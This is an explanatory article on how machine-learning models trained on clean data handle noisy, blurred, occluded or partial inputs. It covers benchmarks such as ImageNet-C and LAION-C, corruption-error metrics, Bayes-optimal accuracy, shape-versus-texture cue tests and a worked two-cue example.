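# How models trained on clean data handle degraded and partial inputs

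## Clean training, degraded inputs and partial cues

Robustness to degraded input is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when its input is noisy, blurred, partly hidden or incomplete. Robustness is lowest in clean-trained models, whose training inputs were all, or nearly all, undamaged and complete. Such a model can do much worse than people on degraded inputs even if it matches them on clean ones.

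*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, April 2017) describes how an online Google service that labels images failed on noisy photographs. The service labelled a photograph of a teapot "Teapot", but its top label became "Biology" after 10% of the image was randomly overwritten with extreme dark or bright values, known as impulse or salt-and-pepper noise. An airplane with 20% noise became "Bird". The speckles are visible, but a person still easily recognises both objects. Across 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the service switched to completely different labels at an average noise level of 14.25%, and 35% was enough for every photograph. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran had no information about the service's training data, so their results don't show that clean training caused the failures.

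*Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that Google's service had become more robust to altered inputs by 2019 but still mislabelled rotated photographs. Newer systems also have this problem. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested a small vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, on images that had been shifted, cropped, rescaled, rotated or overlaid with text. At least one of these changes altered the model's answer for 37.6% of the images, and larger models were no more consistent. However, some of those answers changed from wrong to right, and the most disruptive alteration was pasted text that suggested an answer, which is closer to a planted instruction than to damage.

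### The formal set-up

A classifier f learns from pairs (x, y) drawn from a clean distribution, where x is an input such as a photograph and y is the correct answer. At test time, f receives T(x, s) instead of x. T is a degradation, a change that removes or obscures information in the input without affecting the correct answer, and s is its severity, such as the width of a blur or the share of an object hidden. In the teapot case, T is impulse noise, s is 10%, and y is "teapot". T is usually random, so applying impulse noise twice at the same severity puts the speckles in different places.

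The model's accuracy at severity s is then

A(s) = P( f(T(x, s)) = y ),

with the probability taken over the test pairs and the random draw inside T. A(0) is ordinary clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, average this kind of accuracy over a whole set of degradations and call the result corruption robustness.

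The same setting of s does different amounts of damage to different inputs. For example, an increase in brightness that can make objects in a dark photograph easier to see washes them out in one that is already bright. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures severity with a score based on how much visual information survives in the resulting image. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) covers that scale continuously, from 0 for the original image to 1 for an image that has lost all its visual information. The score suits noise, blur and brightness but does not apply to geometric changes such as rotation.

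### Four kinds of degradation

Degradations affect the information in the input in different ways, so a model would have to do different things to cope with them.

| Effect on the information | Images | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise adds irrelevant variation | Sensor noise in dim light | Street noise behind the speaker | Random wrong letters |
| Filtering weakens one aspect of the signal everywhere | An out-of-focus photograph | A telephone line that cuts off high frequencies | Text without capitals, accents or punctuation |
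| Deletion removes some parts and leaves the rest intact | A parked car in front of half a bicycle | Gaps in a call after lost data packets | Missing words |
| A separate cue becomes unreliable or absent | A failed depth sensor beside a working colour camera | A blocked view of the speaker's lips | A question without the passage it refers to |

Noise and blur have nearly opposite effects on an image. Edges and fine texture make up an image's high-frequency content. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) notes that blur removes high-frequency information while noise adds more of it, so a model that copes with one may not cope with the other. Low contrast belongs with blur because it shrinks the differences between light and dark across the whole image.

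Impulse noise has features of both noise and deletion. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to every pixel value, so each noisy value still contains some information about the original. For impulse noise, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, write the damaged image as (1 − m)·x + m·n, where x is the original image, the mask m is 1 at randomly chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere, and n is randomly black or white. The original value is completely lost wherever m is 1. The effect resembles deleting pixels scattered across the image, except that misleading values fill the gaps and nothing marks which values are false.

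The fourth row concerns systems with more than one source of evidence. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*, list broken sensors, privacy limits and transmission failures among the causes of missing sources, and cite NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, whose inclinometer failed because of temperature cycles on Mars. A source can also keep working but become less reliable. The system in *Brain-Informed Speech Separation for Cochlear Implants* (2026) isolates one voice using a cue from brain recordings that indicates which speaker the listener is attending to. Two of its training schemes add Gaussian noise to that cue because the link between the recording and the speech is often poor in practice.

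### Cues, architectures and inductive bias

A cue is any part or property of the input that helps predict the answer, such as shape, texture or a second input channel. In a photograph of a teapot, the cues include the spout, the glaze and the table underneath. An input is a partial cue when some of the cues present during training are missing or unreliable at test time. The term also covers inputs outside the table's last row, such as a greyscale photograph given to a model trained on colour, although that could equally be classed under filtering.

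Which cues a model uses depends on both its training data and its architecture, the fixed plan of computations whose numerical settings are adjusted during training. Every architecture makes some kinds of solution easier to reach than others, and the training method can favour some solutions too. These preferences, which exist before the model has processed any data, are called inductive bias.

- A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole input, which favours local patterns that can appear anywhere.
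- A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a running summary, which favours solutions that build up evidence in order.
- A transformer cuts the input into pieces, such as words or square patches of an image, and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each piece should draw on every other piece, near or far.

Wiemann and colleagues connect these biases to particular weaknesses. They argue that convolutional networks rely too heavily on local detail, while attention-based networks tend to pick up large-scale features that only happen to accompany the right answer. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which image regions influenced each network's output. These maps are suggestive but cannot rule out other explanations.

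### Wrong labels and adversarial inputs

Label noise is one of two related problems that are also called robustness or noise. The input is fine but the training answer is wrong, as when a sharp photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for regression, where measurement errors can affect the inputs, the outcomes or both. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, explain that wrong labels scatter members of one class through the region of another, while measurement noise mixes the classes along their shared boundary. In theory, both can still reduce accuracy by the same amount.

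Damaged inputs can also lead to wrong labels, since a human annotator is likely to mislabel a badly blurred photograph. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses this connection to build a test of label noise from graded input damage, including image noise, blur and missing table entries. In the set-up above, though, the labels are correct and the damage is to the input x.

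The other related concept is the adversarial example. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, define it as an input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of a correctly classified x and that the model gets wrong. A model is robust at x in this sense only if no such x′ exists. This is a worst-case standard, since an adversary can search for a single change that makes the model fail. Corruption robustness is an average over changes that nobody tailored to the model. Suppose a spam filter fails when one unimportant word is missing from an email. The same text is a degraded input if the word was lost by accident, and an adversarial example if a spammer tested the deletion of each word until the filter failed.

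Hosseini and colleagues described their noise as an attack, and they raised its level in steps until the labels changed. But the pattern of speckles was random and didn't depend on any knowledge of the model, so the noise counts as a degradation here. The result is arguably more worrying than a tailored attack, because a faulty sensor could produce the same noise.

### The best achievable accuracy

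The set-up takes the correct answer y from the original scene and holds it fixed while the input deteriorates. Past some severity, the degraded input no longer determines y. The fragment "b_t" could be bat, bet, bit or but. Zhang and Sun show a photograph of an animal that looks like a cat but could also be a dog seen from behind. Nobody should fault a model for falling short of its clean accuracy on inputs like these.

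The right comparison is with the best accuracy that the remaining information allows. For each degraded input, the ideal classifier picks the most probable answer given everything in that input. Its accuracy is

A*(s) = E[ maxₖ P( y = k | T(x, s) ) ],

where k runs over the possible answers and E is the average over degraded inputs. The quantity 1 − A*(s) is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on the problem. Degradation can lower A* or leave it unchanged but never raise it, because anyone who holds the clean input could degrade it themselves and then apply the same rule. The avoidable part of a model's failure is A*(s) − A(s). The drop from clean accuracy, A(0) − A(s), lumps avoidable and unavoidable losses together.

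A regression example shows how far a model trained on clean data can fall short of the best rule for noisy data. Suppose that y equals x and that an instrument measures x with independent noise, where x and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A model trained on clean readings learns to output the reading unchanged. On noisy readings its mean squared error is 1, the same as if it ignored the instrument and always answered zero. The best possible rule outputs half the reading and has an error of 0.5. So half of the clean-trained model's error is unavoidable given the noise, and the other half comes from applying the clean-data rule to noisy readings. Statisticians call the drop in slope from 1 to 0.5 attenuation.

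Nobody can do this calculation for photographs, because nobody knows the probabilities. Estimating the Bayes error from samples is hard even in small problems. Wheat and colleagues tested several estimators on artificial data with known answers. The best method needed at least 1,000 samples per class to keep the 95% confidence range under five percentage points. It needed 2,500 once each sample had four features, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features.

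Human performance is a rougher measure of how much information a degraded image retains. If people can name the object, the image still contains enough information to identify it. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, used this reasoning to test whether networks lose accuracy because the information is gone or because of a weakness in the networks. Their 15 participants sorted photographs into ten dog breeds. People and networks did about equally well on clean images, but people did much better under heavy noise and blur, even when the networks had extra training on the same distortion. Geirhos (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, found that people were also more robust to reduced contrast, so much of the networks' loss in accuracy was avoidable.

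Human failure on an image does not prove that the information is gone. Shen and colleagues tested 7,718 participants and found no network that matched people across the whole range of severity, but a few networks did slightly better than people at particular levels. At those levels, human accuracy understates A*. Human accuracy also depends on the viewing conditions. Shen and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds, whereas Dodge and Karam's participants spent a median of six seconds on each clean validation image. Hu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by requiring only that a change too small to affect people's decisions should not affect the machine's. For artificial frost, their human experiments put that limit at 0.84 on the scale from 0 to 1.

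Hosseini and colleagues also passed their noisy photographs through a filter that replaces damaged pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, then resubmitted them to the service. The service had labelled the clean version of one gazelle photograph "Mammal" with 92% confidence and "Gazelle" with 91%. With 10% noise, the top labels were "Ecosystem" and "Leaf". After filtering, "Mammal" and "Gazelle" returned at their original confidence levels. The filter used only the noisy image and a general assumption that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the noisy image still contained enough information to identify a gazelle, but the service had failed to use it.

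### Data, order and architecture

A new method might narrow the avoidable gap for any of three reasons. The model may have trained on different data, most obviously a random mixture of clean and degraded examples (mixture training). It may have trained on the same data in a different planned order, called a curriculum, such as from clean to noisy or from blurred to sharp. Or its architecture may have an inductive bias that suits the type of degradation. Researchers can attribute the improvement to one of these only if they hold the other two constant. For instance, comparing two orders shows the effect of order only if both models train on the same number of degraded examples at the same severities.

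Published experiments seldom manage this completely. Wiemann and colleagues alternate clean and noisy passes through the training data, and report that convolutional networks gain more from impulse noise and attention-based ones from Gaussian noise. But in their ImageNet experiments, they trained the convolutional network for 50 passes and the transformer for 30, with different optimisation methods, so architecture was not the only difference between the two. Both networks also started from pre-trained weights, so they had already been trained before the experiment set the order of clean and noisy passes.

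## How brittleness is measured

Comparing models requires a common set of damaged inputs and a common score. For images the standard set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot (the randomness of light itself) and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
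- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of damage comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set. Where possible, the damage also varies randomly within a severity, so no two photographs have the same fog.

The main rule is that a model should not train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well it handles unfamiliar damage. Researchers may add other training data, crop and mirror their images, and use distortions outside the set, such as uniform noise. Anyone who does train on the test corruptions must say so. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation) for tuning a method before the final test.

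### Corruption error

Let E(s, c) be the percentage of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference model, the early convolutional network AlexNet:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean of the 15 corruption errors is the mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A second version first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

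Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

The severity errors below are invented to show the calculation.

| Error (%) | Clean | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 5 | Sum of s = 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 24 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 265 |
| Reference | 43.5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |

The corruption error is 265/395, or 67.1%. For the relative figure, subtracting five times the clean error from each sum gives (265 − 120)/(395 − 217.5) = 145/177.5, or 81.7%. The model makes about two-thirds as many errors as the reference on damaged images, but its accuracy drops about four-fifths as much from clean images to damaged ones.

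Mean corruption error (mCE) and relative mCE can rank models differently because a low clean error improves mCE but not relative mCE. VGG-19, a later convolutional network than AlexNet, gets 27.6% of clean images wrong against AlexNet's 43.5%. It also makes fewer mistakes on damaged images, with an mCE of 88.9% against AlexNet's 100%, but it loses more accuracy to the damage, with a relative mCE of 122.9% against AlexNet's 100%. ResNet-50, a still stronger network, has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that progress from AlexNet to ResNet had barely changed robustness itself, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better overall accuracy.

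A useless classifier that gives the same answer to every image gets a perfect relative mCE of zero, because its error doesn't rise when the images deteriorate. Relative mCE also gives more weight to corruptions that hurt AlexNet less. AlexNet's error rises by 45.1 points under Gaussian noise but only 17.2 under JPEG compression, so each point a model loses to JPEG compression counts 2.6 times as much as a point lost to Gaussian noise. It makes sense to report both mCE and relative mCE alongside clean error.

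Some papers use the name "mCE" for a plain average of error rates, with no division by AlexNet's errors. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports a plain average error of 58.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, and labels it as such. Hendrycks and Dietterich's figure for their ResNet-50 is 76.7%, almost 19 points higher, but most of that gap comes from dividing by AlexNet's errors. Multiplying their scores back by those errors gives a plain average of about 61%, which leaves a difference of about three points. The remaining difference may come from details of training or image storage, since Mintun and colleagues did not save their corrupted images as compressed files. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the formula, the reference model and the image processing all match.

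### Curves, thresholds and shared errors

An average over severities can hide where a model fails. Suppose one model has an error of 50% at every severity, while another has errors of 10, 20, 40, 85 and 95% as severity rises. Both average 50%, but the second is far better for a camera used only in light mist. A plot of accuracy against severity, the function A(s) from the formal set-up, shows the difference. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) plots such curves for people and models on a new set of artificial distortions. On one distortion, which redraws the picture as bent vertical lines, the best person and the best model did about equally well overall, but people beat every model at the highest severity.

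The same curve also gives a threshold, the severity at which accuracy falls to a fixed level such as 50%. The invented model above is right 50% of the time at severity 3. The reference model is right only 40% of the time at severity 1, so its threshold is below severity 1. Thresholds express the gap between a person and a model as an amount of damage, such as how much more blur the person can tolerate before doing as badly as the model.

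In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its original accuracy on a 3-by-3 grid and 28% on a 6-by-6 grid, so its accuracy fell to half somewhere between the two. People kept 76% of theirs on the 6-by-6 grid, the finest tested, so they would fall to half only on a finer grid.

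Thresholds also need careful interpretation. ImageNet-C's severity levels are not evenly spaced, so a gap of one level has no fixed meaning. The continuous scale of visual information that Shen and colleagues used is a better basis. The number of possible answers also matters, since random guessing is right 6.25% of the time with 16 categories and 0.1% of the time with ImageNet's 1,000. A model with poor clean accuracy will reach any fixed accuracy level early, even if its accuracy barely falls as inputs degrade. Burgert and colleagues avoid this last problem by using retained accuracy.

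Two observers can have identical curves and fail on different images. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in 2020, detects this. Let o be the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share is e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Then

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

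If two classifiers are each right on 80% of images, the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.68. Cohen's κ is then 0.5 if the observed agreement is 0.84, and zero if it is 0.68. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, though not necessarily with the same wrong answers.

Li and colleagues found κ values between 0 and 0.4 for people paired with different models, even though the best models matched or beat the best people on accuracy. They conclude that the models use different strategies from people. That is plausible, but unequal accuracy also limits κ. If one observer is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 70% of images, and κ cannot exceed 0.29. A low κ is therefore stronger evidence of different strategies when the two accuracies are close.

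Accuracy also does not measure stability. To measure it, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. They count how often the model's top answer changes. When an image was slowly rescaled, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. This measure does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so it supplements corruption error rather than replacing it.

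### Tests in which cues conflict

None of these scores show which cues a model uses. A cue-conflict test combines two cues that point to different answers, such as the outline of a boat and the surface of a chair. Geirhos and colleagues created the best-known set in 2019 with style transfer, a technique in which a neural network repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. It has 1,280 images in 16 categories. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

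shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

The shape bias ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither shape nor texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias, 80%, as a model with 80% and 20%, although the first model barely recognises anything. Shape bias can also rise because a model has become worse at recognising texture without getting better at recognising shape.

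*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate rates to measure how classifiers handle conflict images, in which the texture and the object belong to different categories. Conflict accuracy is the share of all conflict images on which the model names the object, and texture-choice rate is the share on which it names the texture's category. In one condition, classifiers averaged 100% accuracy when texture and object matched, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed their reliance on texture. On conflict images, their accuracy averaged only 11.4%, with a texture-choice rate of 85.5%.

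The choice of permitted answers also has a large effect on measured shape bias. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all of ImageNet's categories, on average 4% of answers on the 2019 images matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, which implies a shape bias of 16%. When they restricted the same networks to the test's own categories on the same images, the figures were 20% and 30%, which implies a shape bias of 40%.

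The images also cause problems. Burgert and colleagues note that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covers more area than shape. They also note that the original human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, so many textures were ambiguous even to people.

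Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images. Ten categories are recognisable mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Human agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Kim and colleagues score each image as 1/r, where r is the correct answer's position in the model's full ranking, so second place earns 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. Averaging the scores separately for shape and texture gives the model's sensitivity to each cue. On this test a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the 2019 images. However, REFINED-BIAS shows each cue on its own and uses different categories for the two, so it measures how well a model can use a cue, which is not quite the same as which cue determines its answer when both are present.

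### Tests that suppress a cue

A cue-suppression test weakens one cue in an ordinary image and leaves the others as intact as possible. The usual score is relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. A low score suggests that the model relied on the weakened cue.

Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted shape by shuffling squares of the image, weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour. A 3-by-3 shuffle mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 shuffle also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel.

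| Accuracy retained (%) | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

The basic network lost far more accuracy to the fine shuffle than to smoothing. Burgert and colleagues infer that this network depends on local shape and that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias. The two ResNet-50 rows share an architecture, so the difference between them shows that training alone can greatly change how much a network depends on a cue.

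The inference from the columns is weaker, because it compares two different kinds of damage. The fine shuffle may simply destroy more of the information needed to identify the object. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage before comparing the losses. They describe each image with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements, with no neural network involved, and compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

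SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean).

The index is zero when the categories remain as distinct as before and rises as they become less distinct. Jiang and colleagues found that, at similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under Gaussian blur than under a smooth warping of the image. They took this to mean that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

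Besides the matching, Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffle with warping and the edge-preserving filter with Gaussian blur. Burgert and colleagues measured a shape score of 0.66 out of 1 after Gaussian blur and 0.80 after the edge-preserving filter, so some of the loss under blur may come from damaged shape. The index also depends on whether the handcrafted measurements capture the information a network uses. Different tests still give different answers about whether a standard ImageNet network relies more on texture or on shape.

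Park and colleagues test models by suppressing either the texture or the object in an image. They measure whether the model can still name the object when the texture is weakened, and how often it names the texture's category when the object is almost erased. The second score identifies models that answer confidently from a fragile cue when there is hardly any object left to recognise.

### Synthetic corruptions and natural damage

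ImageNet-C's corruptions are generated by software, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) notes that they do not cover all the variation in real images. ImageNet-C applies one main corruption at a time, but a photograph taken from a moving car at dusk may be noisy, blurred and low in contrast at once.

Evidence is mixed on whether better scores carry over to natural changes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) cites earlier work that used ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's validation set, and concluded that methods such as data augmentation (randomly altering the training images) do not significantly improve robustness to natural changes. Mintun and colleagues report that *The Many Faces of Robustness* and a 2020 study by Taori and colleagues reached conflicting conclusions. They suggest that gains carry over only when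 the synthetic and natural changes look alike. This could explain the conflict, because the two studies used different sets of images. Mintun and colleagues did not test their suggestion on real photographs.

One proposed remedy is to test on collected images instead of images altered by a corruption formula. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet categories in other styles and materials, such as toys. The pictures vary in style, however, whereas a wet lens damages the input. ImageNet-R therefore broadens the test but does not establish whether performance on ImageNet-C's simulated fog predicts performance in real fog.

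### Augmentations that resemble the test

Researchers can follow the rule against training on the test corruptions and still train on images that closely resemble them. Mintun and colleagues trained models on images made by overlaying shifted copies of the same picture. None of these images had motion blur, but they looked much like images that did, and the models did far better on motion blur than a model trained on clean images. Training on colour changes gave no such benefit.

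One study passed altered images through a network and compared the average change that each alteration caused in the network's internal features. It defined the distance from a training scheme to a test corruption as the distance from the corruption to the closest of many augmentations sampled from the scheme. It used the closest sample rather than the average because a few similar training examples may be enough to lower error. When models were trained on a blend of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. Across 512 combinations of simple augmentations, a smaller distance went with a lower error for most corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15.

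Their remedy is ImageNet-C-bar, a second set of corruptions. They built 30 candidates and chose ten that were far from ImageNet-C in feature space but equally difficult on average for an ordinary model. The errors below are plain averages for ResNet-50.

| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Gain over ordinary training, old set → new set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
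| AutoAugment (a learned mix of alterations) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of simple alterations) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new set Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Five models that got their robustness mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different architecture, showed no consistent decline, so the new set is not simply harder. The result still depends on which corruptions the set includes. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues recommend using separate sets of dissimilar corruptions for validation and testing, and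 they consider the four spare corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C too similar to the main 15 for this.

### Web-scale training data

ImageNet-C was designed for models trained on a curated collection of mostly clean photographs. Many newer models train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blur, noise and heavy compression are common. These models are not clean-trained, and they may score well only because their training data included the corruptions used in the test.

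Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two image collections have more similar statistics in a network's feature space. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, the benchmark they made to replace it. These figures support the claim that ImageNet-C is more familiar to models trained on web images, but they do not measure how much that familiarity raises any model's score. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the degraded web images.

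LAION-C appears to be the newest general replacement for ImageNet-C. It has six distortions, each at five severities:

- a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures
- shifted strips and colours that imitate a digital glitch
- bent vertical lines
- overlaid geometric shapes
- pasted stickers
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares

Shapes and stickers partly hide the object, although occlusion also has its own benchmarks. The set contains just over 131,000 images, made from 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories. It separates strong models better than older tests do. Across nine models trained on web images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common benchmarks.

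Li and colleagues checked that the distorted images still contained enough information by training one large transformer on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The higher figures are lower bounds on the best achievable accuracy, A*, so most of the original model's errors on vertical lines were avoidable. The accuracy of the 19 human participants is a less reliable guide to A*, because the best model far outperformed the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard, perhaps partly by using the background.

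LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar because they are so artificial. A good score is evidence that a model can cope with something new, but only weak evidence that it can handle fog or a dirty lens. ImageNet-C's corruptions are closer to everyday damage, but a model trained on web images has probably seen similar ones in training, so a good score is weaker evidence that it can cope with something new.

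## Why clean training makes models rely on fragile cues

Training on clean data rewards a model for relying most on the cues that are most precise in that data. This reliance fails when degradation damages the most precise cue more than the others, because the model still weights that cue as if it were precise.

### An example with two cues

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. A model receives two cues, A and B, each equal to y plus independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. Cue A might stand for fine surface detail in a sharp photograph, and cue B for a rough outline.

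The best rule picks the label that makes the observed cues more probable. For a single cue with value a and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

[(a + 1)² − (a − 1)²] / 2σ² = 2a/σ².

The log ratios of independent cues add up, so the best rule weights each cue by 1/σ², the inverse of its variance. The weights are 1/0.01 = 100 for A and 1/0.25 = 4 for B, and the model answers with the sign of

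S = 100A + 4B.

On clean data, S has a mean of 104y and a standard deviation of about 10.2. The mean is more than ten standard deviations from zero, so the rule practically never makes a mistake.

If A picks up extra independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 at test time, the mean of S stays the same, but its standard deviation rises to about 100.5. Accuracy falls to Φ(104/100.5), or about 85%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Weights suited to the noisy data, 0.99 for A and 4 for B, would give 98.7%. Using B alone would give 97.7%, so the clean-trained rule does worse than a rule that ignores A, the best cue in the clean data.

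| Standard deviation of extra noise in A | Accuracy with clean-trained weights (%) | Accuracy with refitted weights (%) | Accuracy with B alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 97.7 |
| 0.5 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 97.7 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 98.0 | 97.7 |

The refitted weights give the best achievable accuracy, A*, which hardly falls, so almost all of the clean-trained model's loss is avoidable. B is still just as informative, but its weight in the clean-trained model is too small to correct A's mistakes. At a noise level of 1, A alone would give 84.0% accuracy, so B adds only about one point.

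A more flexible model could estimate how noisy each input is and adjust its weights to match. It could learn this from noisy examples, but clean training provides none.

### Silent and misleading cues

When a cue is missing altogether, the loss of accuracy depends on the value that replaces it. If A is always 0, then S = 4B and accuracy is 97.7%, the highest possible without A. If A is always +1, then S = 100 + 4B. B would have to fall below −25 to change the answer, so the model always answers +1 and is right 50% of the time.

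Neither version of A contains any information about y. Zero is harmless only because it lies halfway between the two classes. If A had been centred on 0 for one class and 2 for the other, the model would treat a dead sensor's zero as strong evidence for the first class, and accuracy would again be 50%. Even a small offset lowers accuracy. With A stuck at 0.05, accuracy is about 65%, because the large weight on A turns that constant into a bias that often outweighs B.

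### Fine detail and texture

Real networks have to learn to compute their cues from pixels. If one cue already gives the right answer on nearly every training image, training has few errors left to correct by learning a second. In sharp photographs, cue A could plausibly be fine detail or surface texture. Both are visible across most of the object, but noise can hide them and blur can remove them.

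In the best-known version of this argument, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) concluded from their cue-conflict test that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks are biased towards texture, while people rely mainly on shape. They also claimed that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The same year, Brendel and Bethge found that models limited to small local features did surprisingly well on ImageNet, so the training task does little to make a network learn an object's overall outline.

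Later work, some of it reviewed by Burgert and colleagues, has supported some of this account and disputed the rest. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) traced texture bias mainly to training objectives and data augmentation, which changed it more than architecture did. Other researchers found shape information in the deeper layers of networks that did not consistently use it to classify. This resembles the two-cue model, in which cue B is available but has little influence.

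The evidence that shape bias improves robustness is weaker. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) found that training on restyled images can improve robustness independently of shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises. A training method can therefore raise both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other.

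Researchers also dispute whether standard networks prefer texture at all, since cue-suppression tests have produced conflicting results. Burgert and colleagues caution that some of the modern ResNet-50's advantage on shuffled images in their own test may come from familiarity. Modern training recipes often include augmentations that cut out parts of the image, which somewhat resembles shuffling its squares.

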